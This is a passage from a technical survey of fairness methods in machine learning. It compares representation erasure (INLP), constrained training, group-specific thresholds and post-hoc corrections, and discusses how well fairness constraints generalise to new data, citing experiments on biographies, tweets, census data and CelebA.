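They also tested each half of their penalty separately. On the biographies, raising the weight on the worse-served group alone reduced the gap to 9.0 points, a smaller gap than with the full penalty, but the F-score fell to 80.0%. Lowering the weight on the better-served group alone increased the gap to 19.2 points and cut the F-score to 76.7%. On the tweets, the full penalty produced a smaller gap than either half.

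### How much depends on tuning

INLP's gap of 36.8 points on the tweets was far from its best. In *fairlib*, a software library with 14 debiasing methods, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) searched more settings and changed how they selected models. On the same two tasks, INLP then had a gap of 14.4 points on the tweets at 73.3% accuracy, and 11.4 points on the biographies at 82.3% accuracy. The loss-gap penalty had a gap of 10.8 points on the tweets at 75.3% accuracy, and 11.1 points on the biographies at 81.8% accuracy.

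INLP therefore did nearly as well as the penalty on the biographies but still did worse on the tweets. Its new gap on the tweets was slightly smaller than the constrained model's 15.9 points in the earlier comparison, though INLP was about two percentage points less accurate. The library has no version of Subramanian and colleagues' constrained model, so nobody knows how much that model would have gained from the same effort. The INLP figures also come from a single run, and its results depend heavily on the random seed.

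The selection rule can decide which method looks best. In one example on the biographies, Shen and colleagues compared INLP with the contrastive method, using a fairness score where 1 means no TPR gap. When accuracy had to be at least 70%, INLP was fairer, scoring about 0.95 against about 0.89. When fairness had to be at least 0.96, the contrastive method was more accurate, at about 53% against about 49%.

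Their preferred rule selects the model closest to an ideal point that combines the best accuracy and the best fairness. This avoids setting a budget, but it still relies on the judgement that a point of accuracy is worth the same as a point of fairness.

INLP also does fairly well on individual professions in the biographies. Zhu and colleagues found that it widened the gap between men and women in 14% of professions, while three other methods, none of them constrained training, each widened it in 39%.

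### Classifiers built on large language models

Many developers now classify text by prompting a large language model instead of training a classifier. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) tested this approach with Google's PaLM 2 on a large collection of public comments. With a plain prompt, PaLM 2 flagged harmless comments about Muslims as toxic 1.89 times as often as those about Christians, and harmless comments about Jewish people 1.48 times as often. A logistic regression trained on PaLM 2's representations was more accurate, but its ratios were higher, at 2.24 and 1.71.

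Even with a request for fairness in the prompt, false positive rates for both groups were about 40% higher than for comments about Christians. This is not very surprising, since the model classifies one comment at a time and equal rates depend on many decisions together. Applying a fairness penalty while training a classifier on the representations generally gave a better trade-off than correcting the outputs afterwards, but developers cannot use this penalty on a prompted model they do not train.

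Providers of the most capable commercial models usually withhold the weights and representations too, so INLP has nothing to edit. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, show that fairness constraints can still be applied. Their method prompts the model for the task label and the person's group, and records the probabilities it assigns to each answer. The developer then trains a small classifier on these probabilities with an ordinary fairness method, such as the exponentiated-gradient reduction, without changing the language model.

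They tested this with GPT-4o and three open models, on the biographies, the toxic comments and three tabular datasets. With the open models, they could also train fair classifiers directly on the representations. The classifiers trained on probabilities generally had better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, mostly because the training sets were small. For 28 professions and two genders, the probabilities are 56 numbers per biography, while a representation from the smallest model has 4,096. In tests on census data, the classifiers trained on representations did better once there were enough training examples.

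Unlike erasure, this method deliberately gives the classifier an estimate of each person's group. Leaving that estimate out usually made the trade-off worse, but it made little difference on the biographies because the probabilities for the 28 professions already predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 88%. Like the results for Gate, this suggests that a classifier can use information about group membership and still be fair, although the comparison did not include INLP. Some organisations may still object to a system that infers people's race or religion, even to treat them more equally.

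### Choosing between them in practice

INLP normally retrains the final classifier after editing the representations. A developer who can do that can also train the classifier under fairness constraints on frozen representations, as Shen and colleagues did on the tweets. The usual argument for INLP, that retraining is sometimes impossible, is therefore not enough reason to choose it when the encoder is the only part that can't be retrained.

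The case for erasure is stronger when the developer can retrain neither the encoder nor the classifier but can edit the representations passed between them, or when other people will train the classifiers. But a developer who sees only a model's outputs can still fit a small constrained classifier to them. Full constrained training, which also trains the encoder, requires the most access. Subramanian and colleagues tested this version on the hate-speech tweets.

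INLP takes less compute than constrained training of a whole network, because one series of projections provides a candidate model after every step, while constrained training usually needs a new run for each tolerance. If the encoder is frozen, each constrained run trains only a small classifier, and the difference in compute may hardly matter.

Erasure has a clearer advantage when several tasks use the same representation. A constraint applies to one classifier and one task label, so an organisation with ten tasks has to write and enforce ten sets of constraints. It can use one edited representation for all ten, although each new classifier may bring back part of the gap. He et al. derive a formula that estimates how much performance a linear classifier will lose on a task before any editing is done, and its predictions tracked the measured losses across 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA.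 A developer could use the formula to decide which tasks can share an edited representation.

Both methods normally need group labels for training, though not for new decisions. The need for labels can be a serious obstacle, because many organisations do not collect data on race or religion, or may not use it. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of erasure that uses people's descriptions of themselves instead. The paper studies answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the task is to predict whether readers found an answer helpful. The method finds and deletes the directions in the answers' representations that vary most closely with the profile texts of the people who wrote them.

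This often matched or outperformed erasure with explicit labels for attributes such as gender, country and reputation, possibly because a profile contains many clues, so a single edit can reduce several kinds of bias. It works only if the profile reveals the same information about a person's group as the answer does. If an author's writing suggests a nationality that the profile doesn't, the edit may not remove that information.

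Constrained training cannot do without group labels as easily as erasure can, because it has to count each group's errors to check whether a limit holds. Erasure can be trained without the labels, but Shao and colleagues still needed them to find out whether the gaps had shrunk.

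## The case for group-specific thresholds instead of constrained training

Constrained training builds the fairness limit into the model. Some researchers think this is unnecessary when the aim is equal error rates. They would train the most accurate model they can and then choose a separate cut-off for each group. Cruz and Hardt tested this approach against many others on tabular data and found none that did better at any level of fairness.

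### Choosing cut-offs from ROC curves

Hardt and colleagues proposed the method in 2016. A developer takes a trained model's scores for people whose group and true label are known. For each group, the developer plots the TPR against the FPR at every cut-off, which gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Strict cut-offs, which accept hardly anyone, give points near the bottom left, and lenient ones give points near the top right. The more informative the scores are for a group, the closer its curve comes to the top-left corner, where the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0.

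Equal opportunity requires groups to match only on their true positive rate. The developer picks a target rate, such as 0.80, and gives each group the cut-off at which its own ROC curve reaches that target. The groups' false positive rates may still differ. A quick search finds the target that leads to the fewest mistakes.

Equalized odds is harder because the groups must have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), and their ROC curves may not cross at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions. Suppose scores are less informative for women, and the best compromise for them is a TPR of 0.70 with an FPR of 0.20. For men, one cut-off gives a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.05, and a much lower one gives 1.00 and 0.65. The classifier accepts every man above the higher cut-off, refuses every man below the lower one, and accepts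 a random quarter of those in between. Men's TPR is then 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70 and their FPR is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.20, the same as women's.

An ordinary cut-off might have given men a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10. Requiring exact equality therefore makes both rates worse for men without helping women, which is levelling down again. Hardt and colleagues see this as a useful incentive, because a company can then do better only by improving its predictions for the group with the least informative scores.

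"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated what each rule would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. In its model, the lender profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
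| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts. Equal opportunity closed that gap and cost about 7% of the profit. Equalized odds cost nearly 20%, because it also stopped the lender from benefiting from the scores' greater accuracy for white people.

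### Adding a tolerance

Developers usually apply this method to make rates exactly equal, while constrained training normally allows a deviation of up to ν. Many comparisons therefore set a strict version of one method against a relaxed version of the other. Cruz and Hardt removed this difference with a linear program that chooses an FPR and a TPR for each group:

minimise Σ_g [n_g FPR_g + π_g (1 − TPR_g)]

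subject to |FPR_g − FPR_h| ≤ ν and |TPR_g − TPR_h| ≤ ν for every pair of groups g and h

Here π_g is the share of the whole population that is in group g and truly positive, and n_g is the share that is in group g and truly negative. The sum is the overall error rate. Each group's pair of rates must also be achievable with some cut-off or random mixture of cut-offs. The tolerance applies to the gap between each pair of groups, not to each group's deviation from the overall rate.

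Solving the program usually takes a few seconds. A small tolerance can make random decisions unnecessary, because each group can stay closer to its own best point. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, a tolerance of 0.05 was enough.

### The multiplier as a shift in the cut-off

There is a theoretical reason to expect cut-offs to be sufficient. Suppose the developer knows each person's exact probability p of being truly positive, and group a has a higher TPR than group b. To make as few mistakes as possible while keeping the gap within ν, the developer minimises the Lagrangian

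error rate + λ(TPR_a − TPR_b − ν)

Accepting a member of a is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing them is a mistake with probability p, so accepting adds 1 − 2p mistakes on average. On the same scale, it raises a's TPR by p/π_a. Accepting therefore lowers the Lagrangian if

1 − 2p + λp/π_a < 0, or p > 1/(2 − λ/π_a)

For a member of b, accepting narrows the gap, so the sign of the last term changes and the cut-off is 1/(2 + λ/π_b).

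If π_a and π_b are both 0.25 and λ is 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.625 for group a and 0.417 for group b. Someone with a probability of 0.5 would be refused in group a and accepted in group b. With no constraint, λ is zero and both cut-offs are 0.5, so the multiplier only moves them apart. If λ reaches 0.25, group a's cut-off is 1, and the classifier accepts only people in that group whose probability is 1. A developer can find the right λ by trying values on stored scores, without retraining.

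In the A and B example, π_A is 0.4 and π_B is 0.04. A multiplier of 0.02 gives cut-offs of 0.51 for A and 0.40 for B, the same pair that appeared under levelling down.

Yang and colleagues, in their 2025 work on optimal classifiers, derive a version for any number of groups and for limits on deviation from the overall rate, the form |φ_g − φ| ≤ ν. Let λ_g be positive for a group at its upper limit, negative for one at its lower limit, and zero for the rest. If both kinds of mistake count equally, group g's cut-off for equal opportunity is

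1/(2 − λ_g/π_g + Λ/π)

where Λ is the sum of the multipliers and π is the share of the whole population that is truly positive. The last term appears because every group's decisions affect the overall rate. Even a group well within its limits can therefore have its cut-off moved slightly. Group A is in this position if only B is at its limit. With λ_B at −0.022, the formula gives 0.51 for A and 0.40 for B, as before.

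Real models only estimate the probability p, but Hardt and colleagues prove that good estimates are enough for a nearly optimal result. Their bound depends on d, the largest difference, at any cut-off and within any group and true class, between the share of people whose estimated probability is above the cut-off and the share whose exact probability is. For losses between 0 and 1, choosing cut-offs on the estimates adds at most about 2.8d to the lowest possible loss, or at most 0.057 when d is 0.02. Nobody can measure d in practice, because the exact probabilities are unknown, so experiments have to show whether real scores are good enough.

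### Comparing methods by unprocessing

Two trained models can be hard to compare if one is more accurate and the other is fairer. Cruz and Hardt make them comparable through "unprocessing", which keeps a constrained model's scores but replaces its cut-offs with those that give the highest accuracy, regardless of the gap between groups.

Suppose a constrained model has 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.03, while an ordinary model has 83% accuracy and a gap of 0.20, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 82%, its scores are less useful than the ordinary model's. Cruz and Hardt would expect the ordinary model, with group-specific thresholds, to reach at least 80% accuracy at a gap of 0.03.

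They tested this idea on 11,000 models and six tabular datasets. Five were large US census tasks, which they ran once with four racial groups and once with two, and the sixth was a smaller survey of medical care, which made 11 settings. In each setting they trained 50 versions of each of 20 combinations of a learning algorithm (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks or logistic regression) with one of five fairness methods or none. They then took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data and chose its group cut-offs for a range of tolerances. They compared the results with all the other models on test data.

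In every setting, thresholds on that one model matched or beat everything else, within 95% confidence intervals. Agarwal and colleagues had found in 2018 that thresholds sometimes caused more errors than their reduction method at a similar gap between groups. Differences in tolerance or in the underlying models might explain part of the disagreement.

On the census income task, constrained models also had about the same accuracy and gaps between groups as unconstrained ones after unprocessing. This would follow from the threshold derivation if the constraint mostly shifts thresholds and leaves the scores about as informative as before.

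Plain gradient boosting was the most accurate model on the income and health insurance tasks, but on the other three tasks, the most accurate model used a fairness method. For commuting time and employment, it was gradient boosting on data from which a fairness method had removed correlations with race. For address changes, it was gradient boosting with the grid-search version of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction. Cruz and Hardt reason that these fairness methods must have found more accurate scores, possibly because they use more computing power. The results are therefore good evidence for setting cut-offs as a last step, but weaker evidence for leaving fairness methods out of training.

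Setting group-specific thresholds is clearly faster than some forms of constrained training. The exponentiated-gradient reduction took about ten times as long to train as gradient boosting alone, while choosing thresholds added little time. But FairGBM, a constrained form of gradient boosting, also added relatively little.

Some of the 11 settings were easy because there was almost nothing to correct. With only two groups, the most accurate model already had a largest gap below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 on two of them. The confidence intervals were wide on the medical survey, which had 49,075 people. The five tasks with four groups are a more convincing test.

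### When a finished model has lost information

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that correcting a model after training can fail completely. In its example, half the population is truly positive, and the classifier sees only a person's group and one other feature, each coded 0 or 1. Suppose the group matches the true label 90% of the time and the feature matches it 80% of the time, independently of each other given the label.

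The most accurate classifier ignores the feature, accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, and is wrong 10% of the time. Its output depends only on the person's group, so a post-hoc correction can only change the share of each group accepted at random. Equalized odds requires these shares to be equal, which makes the corrected classifier wrong half the time. A classifier trained under the constraint could use the feature alone, which satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of 20%.

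The failure disappears if the model outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In group 1, people have a 97% chance of being positive if the feature is 1 and a 69% chance if it is 0. In group 0, the chances are 31% and 3%. A cut-off of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 accepts exactly the people whose feature is 1, which is the fair solution. The failure therefore doesn't contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which assumes accurate probabilities.

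Predicting probabilities doesn't help if the model is too limited to learn them. Woodworth and colleagues also consider a linear model that can use only one feature. Even when trained to predict probabilities, it uses group membership and ignores the other feature, and the correction again does no better than chance. They recommend a fairness constraint during training, followed by a correction on separate data.

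Cruz and Hardt reply that no such failure occurred in their experiments, probably because gradient boosting gives nearly optimal scores on large tables. They did not test text or images, where their result may not hold. In the earlier comparison on toxic comments, a fairness penalty during training generally did better than correcting the outputs afterwards.

### Lotteries, separate cut-offs and the law

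The random decisions used for equalized odds are open to the same objections as any stochastic classifier. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) also points out that the randomization can differ between groups. In the example with men and women, some men have a 25% chance of acceptance, while no decision about a woman is random. Two groups can thus have equal error rates while their members face different odds. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because it needs only one fixed cut-off per group.

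Separate cut-offs also require knowing each person's group at decision time. People may refuse to give this information, and the law may forbid its use. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds that include race and sex. A US lender that set cut-offs by race, as in the credit-score example, would run a serious legal risk.

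Constrained training can produce a classifier that does not use a person's group as an input, which appears to be an advantage, but the trained model may learn something close to separate cut-offs anyway. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the Pareto frontier uses a fixed cut-off for each group, regardless of how the developer arrived at the rule. The proof allows rules to use group membership. It covers only one fairness measure at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds.

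Wilms and Heitz then examined a classifier trained on Adult by another method, which balanced accuracy against the difference in acceptance rates and had no access to the protected attribute. They sorted people by their estimated probability of a high income and checked whom the classifier accepted. At its most accurate setting, both groups had about the same cut-off. When the difference in acceptance rates had to be small, the classifier accepted one group at lower probabilities than the other, presumably by inferring group membership from other features. The change was gradual instead of a sharp cut-off, but it went in the direction the theorem predicts.

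This is only one example, though Wilms and Heitz expect other methods to behave similarly. They ask whether such a model should count as discriminatory if openly using separate cut-offs does. A law that refers specifically to cut-off scores might still treat the two approaches differently, even when they lead to nearly the same decisions.

Their theorem also allows rules that accept people *below* a cut-off. In one of their examples, a treatment helps ill patients and harms healthy ones by the same amount, and fairness is defined as equal average benefit. In an artificial population, once the permitted gap was small enough, the best rule treated the members of one group who were least likely to be ill. This lowers that group's average benefit towards the other group's, an extreme form of levelling down. Equal opportunity never requires such a rule, because its optimal classifier uses ordinary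 cut-offs.

### Corrections that do not need group membership

A post-hoc correction can also work without knowing anyone's group. Yang and colleagues show that the optimal classifier then replaces membership with its probability. Let q be the probability that someone belongs to b, given their features and assuming they are truly positive. With the earlier values of 0.25 for π_a and π_b and 0.1 for λ, the person's cut-off is

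1/(1.6 + 0.8q)

The cut-off is 0.625, as before, for someone certain to belong to a, and 0.417 for someone certain to belong to b. It is 0.5 for someone equally likely to belong to either, and 0.431 for someone with a q of 0.9. The system now estimates a person's race or sex instead of collecting it.

Yang and colleagues turned this formula into a training-time method and a post-hoc method. Both aim for the same optimal classifier, but the training-time method often had the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Its advantage was larger on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, than on Adult. COMPAS is smaller, which makes the probabilities harder to estimate, so the theoretical case for post-hoc correction may be weakest when data are scarce.

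Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, take existing fairness penalties for training and use them to correct a finished model. Their method adds a second function T to the model's score:

new score(x) = original score(x) + T(x)

The developer trains only T, minimising the difference between the new and original outputs plus a weighted fairness penalty. T depends on a person's features x, so the system does not need to know their group when making a decision.

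A post-hoc correction can minimise the distance from the original model's outputs instead of minimising error directly. In linear regression, any other linear model's squared error on the training data equals the original model's error plus the squared distance between their predictions. The original error is fixed, so minimising the distance also minimises the error. Țifrea and colleagues prove an equivalent result for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. For these models, training with the fairness penalty from the start and correcting afterwards have the same solution at every value of the penalty coefficient.

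The proof does not cover neural networks, but the two approaches had similar Pareto frontiers in Țifrea and colleagues' experiments, even when T was a linear function added to a three-layer network. For MinDiff, a penalty on differences between groups, computing the whole frontier on Adult took 85.4 minutes with ordinary training and 11.7 minutes with *FRAPPÉ*, including the time to train the original model. They tested only fixed penalties, though they say their framework extends easily to constraints. With a penalty, a developer still has to find the right coefficient, but each attempt takes much less time with *FRAPPÉ*.

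*FRAPPÉ* had a larger advantage when few people in the training data had group labels. With so few labels, ordinary training with MinDiff overfitted the fairness penalty, and measures to prevent this made the predictions less accurate. In the most extreme case, ordinary training with MinDiff could not beat a crude method that gives some people the favourable outcome at random. *FRAPPÉ* reached similarly small gaps and kept its accuracy, because it learned to predict from all the data and used the group labels only for the correction.

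Țifrea and colleagues also compared *FRAPPÉ* with FairProjection, a strong post-hoc method that transforms scores differently for each group. With random forests, *FRAPPÉ* could cut violations of equalized odds by a further 32% to 53%, depending on the dataset, without raising prediction error by more than 2%. They credit this to T using all of a person's features. If so, adjusting scores by group alone may not be enough when the original scores are far from optimal. On Adult, T was correlated with sex and, among people of the same sex, with marital status and family relationship. An organisation would have to decide whether it could defend adjusting people's scores on that basis.

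*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* extends the theory to more than two classes, again without using group membership at decision time. It proves that its training-time and post-hoc methods both approach the same Pareto frontier as the amount of data grows and the estimates improve. The post-hoc method depends on how well separate models estimate the label and the group, while the training-time method depends on how well the optimiser solves the constrained problem.

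Its experiments on CelebA's photographs compare training-time methods only with each other and post-hoc methods only with each other, so they do not show which kind works better on images. On two tabular datasets, the researchers also trained a model under a constraint until it reached a certain level of fairness, then corrected its outputs. The results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone, so the two-step approach that Woodworth and colleagues recommend may help little when either step already works well.

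## Whether the constraint holds for people outside the training data

A developer can count errors only for people whose true answers are already recorded, but the classifier will make decisions about others. A model that on the training data meets every fairness limit may break one on new data by chance, or because it fits the training examples too closely. Wrong group labels and changes in the population can have the same effect.

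### Forty people and a tolerance of 0.02

In the A and B example, B's true positive rate (TPR) of 0.65 is computed from 40 people. If they are a random sample, its standard error, the typical distance between a sample's rate and the whole population's, is √(0.65 × 0.35/40), or about 0.075. A's rate is computed from 400 people and has a standard error of 0.018. Yet the group weights that Subramanian and colleagues tried would allow B a deviation of only 0.02. Reducing B's standard error to even 0.01 would require about 2,300 positives instead of 40.

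Suppose a corrected classifier finds 85% of positives in both groups in the population, and an auditor checks it on a new sample in which it finds 340 of group A's 400 positives. The sample rates match only if the classifier finds exactly 34 of group B's 40 positives, which has a probability of about 17%. An audit that requires equal rates would therefore fail this fair classifier about five times in six.

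The weights set the tightest limits on the groups with the noisiest rates. A group of n people has n/γ_g positives, so the standard error of its rate grows with √(γ_g/n), while its limit shrinks to ν/γ_g. Raising γ_g from A's 2 to B's 5 makes the standard error about four times as large relative to the limit. B is also a quarter of A's size, which doubles that ratio.

Adding groups makes it more likely that one fails by chance. If 16 separate groups truly have equal TPRs, each measured with a standard error of 0.05, the largest measured deviation will exceed 0.10 about half the time. Each new attribute also divides the same people into smaller groups. For demographic parity between two groups, *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) bounds how far the gap in training can differ from the gap in the population. The bound contains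 the factor 1/p₀ + 1/p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. This factor is 4 for groups of equal size, 6.25 for an 80–20 split and 101 if one group is 1% of the population.

Collecting more data from B would help, but equal sample sizes do not guarantee that both groups are equally protected from estimation error. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) points out that when two groups share one predictor, the same error in estimating it can hurt one group more than the other, because their features are distributed differently.

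This noise affects every alternative method too. Anyone checking a penalised model or an edited representation still has only 40 positives from group B, and a developer who sets B's cut-off chooses it using the same 40.

### Limits that fail half the time

Minimising the loss pushes a model right up to any fairness limit that reduces accuracy, so even a slight unfavourable difference in new data breaks the limit. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that for one such constraint, in a smooth problem with a unique solution, the probability of violating it in the population approaches one half as the training data grow. The violations do get smaller with more data.

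When several constraints are at their limits, the chance of satisfying all of them on new data falls exponentially with the number of constraints, to one in sixteen for four independent constraints. This fits the earlier experiment on Adult, in which two groups met their limits exactly in training and fell just short on test data.

Overfitting is a separate problem, because it makes the average gap larger on new data than in training. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as the expected difference between the two gaps. A fixed penalty sets no limit on the gap, but a developer who tunes its coefficient until the model just meets a target faces the same even odds of missing it on new data. So does a developer who chooses group thresholds that just meet a tolerance.

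### Separate data for the multipliers

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) propose choosing the multipliers on separate validation data, as developers routinely do for settings such as step sizes. The model player minimises the loss and the weighted surrogate violations on one half of the data, while the multiplier player counts real violations on the other half. If the model memorises its own half, the gap still appears in the other half, so the multipliers keep rising. Because the two players have different objectives, the method builds on the proxy-Lagrangian.

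A guarantee for an ordinary constrained model gets weaker as the model gets more flexible, because a flexible model has more ways to satisfy the constraints by accident. In the two-dataset method, the second half affects the model only through the multipliers. Suppose the multipliers can take only a finite set of values. The first half of the data then determines one model for each value, and the second half merely chooses from this list. The chance of being misled depends on the length of the list, however many parameters each model has. With probability 1 − δ, the violation in the population differs from the one measured on the second half by less than

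r √[(m ln(10b/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2n]

Here m is the number of constraints, n is the number of people in the second half, ε sets how finely the multipliers vary, r is the range of one person's contribution to a constraint, and b is the largest loss one person can cause. With four constraints, 10,000 people, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05, and r = b = 1, the bound is 0.04. Raising the number of constraints to 160 raises the bound to 0.24.

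The bound still depends on how rare a group is. Group B's positives make up 4% of the data, so each one has a weight of 25 in the average that measures B's true positive rate, which makes r about 25. With r this large, the bound exceeds 1 even with only four constraints, so it gives no guarantee.

The theorems also assume either a procedure that always finds a nearly optimal model or a strongly convex loss, and neither assumption fits an ordinary neural network. Cotter and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with simpler algorithms that have no guarantee.

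The first experiment used artificial data designed to encourage overfitting. The classifier had to tell which of two overlapping clouds a point came from, with a TPR of at least 97%. Over ten runs, using separate data brought the test TPR closer to the requirement but slightly reduced accuracy. The benefit was largest for networks with 100 hidden units and smallest for linear models.

The second experiment used four real datasets. Communities and Crime, which classifies US communities as high-crime or low-crime, had limits on false positive rates for eight groups. Entity Resolution, a private Google dataset about whether two descriptions refer to the same business, had 19 constraints, most of them minimum TPRs. Adult had a minimum acceptance rate for each of four groups, and COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, had a maximum TPR for each of four. The results on test data, averaged over 100 runs,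 were:

| Dataset | Unconstrained: error | Largest violation | Same data for both: error | Largest violation | Separate data: error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 14.2% | 0.300 | 17.3% | 0.022 | 19.9% | −0.008 |
| Entity Resolution | 15.6% | 0.278 | 22.2% | 0.073 | 22.1% | 0.072 |
| Adult | 15.6% | 0.075 | 15.6% | 0.011 | 16.9% | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 0.046 | 35.3% | 0.038 | 37.8% | 0.004 |

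A negative number means that the limits held with room to spare. On COMPAS, the unconstrained network exceeded its limit by only 0.004 on the training data but by 0.046 on the test data. Multipliers set on the training examples therefore had almost no violation to correct, and the test violation fell only to 0.038. Setting them on separate data reduced it to 0.004.

On Entity Resolution, splitting the data made no difference. The models exceeded their limits even on the data used to set the multipliers, so poor generalisation was not the only problem.

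On the other three datasets, using separate data raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, presumably because the model learned from half as many examples. The experiment does not show whether training on all the data with a tighter tolerance would have raised the error rate less.

Group thresholds can avoid most of this kind of overfitting with fewer resources. The correction that Woodworth and colleagues recommend also uses separate data, but it fits only a few numbers per group, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the complexity of the original model either. It still needs data from enough people in each group to estimate those numbers.

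### A margin with a chosen failure rate

Xue and colleagues keep all the data together and tighten the constraint by an amount that depends on its noise:

measured violation + z × standard error of the violation ≤ 0

Setting z to 0 gives the ordinary constraint, which fails half the time. Setting it to 1.645 makes a single constraint hold with about 95% probability when the sample is large. Suppose B's TPR must not fall more than 0.10 below the overall TPR, and both groups' rates are close to 0.85. The standard error of B's shortfall is then about 0.054, so the measured shortfall can be at most 0.10 − 1.645 × 0.054, or about 0.011.

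With a limit of 0.02 in both directions, even a measured deviation of zero would fail. A rate close to 0 or 1 varies less between samples, so a classifier could pass by accepting over 99% or under 1% of actual positives in both groups. Requiring more certainty than the data can support therefore pushes training towards a useless classifier.

The extra term can make a convex constraint non-convex. Xue and colleagues therefore require the constraint to hold under every slight reweighting of the training examples, which adds approximately the same margin and works with ordinary multiplier updates.

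They tested this with logistic regression on Adult, setting limits from 0.01 to 0.05 on the difference in acceptance rates between men and women. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary constraint held about half the time. The versions calibrated to hold with probability 60%, 75%, 90% and 95% each held about that often. The error rate was about two percentage points higher with the 95% version than with the ordinary constraint.

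In the same tests, the two-dataset method met the limit only slightly more often than the ordinary constraint did, and its error rate varied more. This doesn't contradict the earlier table, which reports the size of violations, not how often they occur. A model exactly at its limit on the second half of the data will still exceed it on about half of all new samples. Logistic regression also overfits relatively little on Adult, so there was less overfitting for separate data to correct. For a developer who must meet a limit with a simple model, the calibrated constraint seems better.

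The margin must grow with the number of constraints, because two independent constraints that each hold with 95% probability hold together only about 90% of the time. If 80 independent groups were all at their limits, a 95% chance of satisfying every constraint would require a margin of about 3.2 standard errors for each. The theory also assumes a large sample and a fixed number of parameters. If a network labels every training example correctly, its measured violation and standard error are both zero, so it gets no margin in the case where a margin matters most.

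### A tolerance of zero

A developer might require exact equality to avoid these choices. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) shows that multipliers can handle equality constraints, but under stronger assumptions than limits on gaps require. Some model must still satisfy the constraints after any small change to their targets, in either direction. This assumption fails if groups A and B must both match the overall rate, because both can't be above average at once, so the developer has to drop the redundant constraint.

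Their theorem bounds the difference between the best loss in the population and the value found from the sample. One part of the bound is the sampling error multiplied by one plus the total size of the multipliers. Stricter limits usually increase the multipliers, which weakens the bound. The smallest sample in the problem determines the sampling error, and in the example this would be B's 40 positives. A richer model reduces another part of the bound but typically increases the sampling error.

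The bound applies to the loss, so it does not determine how far the trained model's rates will differ on new data. Barthakur and Chamon found, on ten random splits of COMPAS, that requiring exact demographic parity left about the same disparity as allowing a tolerance of 0.0001, while a tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably more.

### Networks that memorise the training data

If networks level down because they memorise their training images, as Zietlow and colleagues think, fairness should also generalise poorly. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found such poor generalisation in *FIFA*, using networks trained on CelebA's photographs. The violation of equalized odds changed more than ten times as much between training and test data as the error rate did.

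Their remedy is to keep the decision boundary further from members of small groups. During training, FIFA subtracts an amount from the score of each example's correct class:

Δ = C/ñ^(1/4) + δ

The developer chooses C. The adjusted sample size ñ is smaller for classes with few examples, or with few examples from one group, and δ gives the smaller group within a class an extra margin. The network must then score the correct class well above the others before its loss becomes small. This helps because a group's likely error on new data falls both with the number of examples and with their distance from the boundary, so a larger distance can partly make up for having few examples. The system needs group labels only during training.

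Deng and colleagues combined FIFA with the grid-search version of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction and trained a network to recognise blond hair, with equalized odds between men and women. They compared it with ordinary training and with LDAM, an older method that sets margins by class size alone. The violations were:

| Tolerance | Ordinary: training | Test | LDAM: training | Test | FIFA: training | Test |
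|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 17.9% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | 11.4% | 26.2% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 2.7% |

LDAM accounts for most of the improvement, so using margins seems to matter more than FIFA's particular formula. The table also overstates FIFA's performance, because Deng and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test data, and FIFA has the most settings to choose from. That may be why its violations were sometimes smaller on test data than in training. But FIFA still clearly outperformed ordinary training when they repeated the runs 20 times with the chosen settings. With logistic regression, it helped on the Adult dataset and made almost no difference on a Dutch one.

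Constraints on many groups can fail on new data even when they work well in training. *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) studies pruning, which deletes many of a network's parameters so that it can run on small devices. Pruning often reduces accuracy much more for some groups than for others. The paper's constraints limit how far any group's loss of accuracy may exceed that of the whole population, and they cover up to hundreds of groups.

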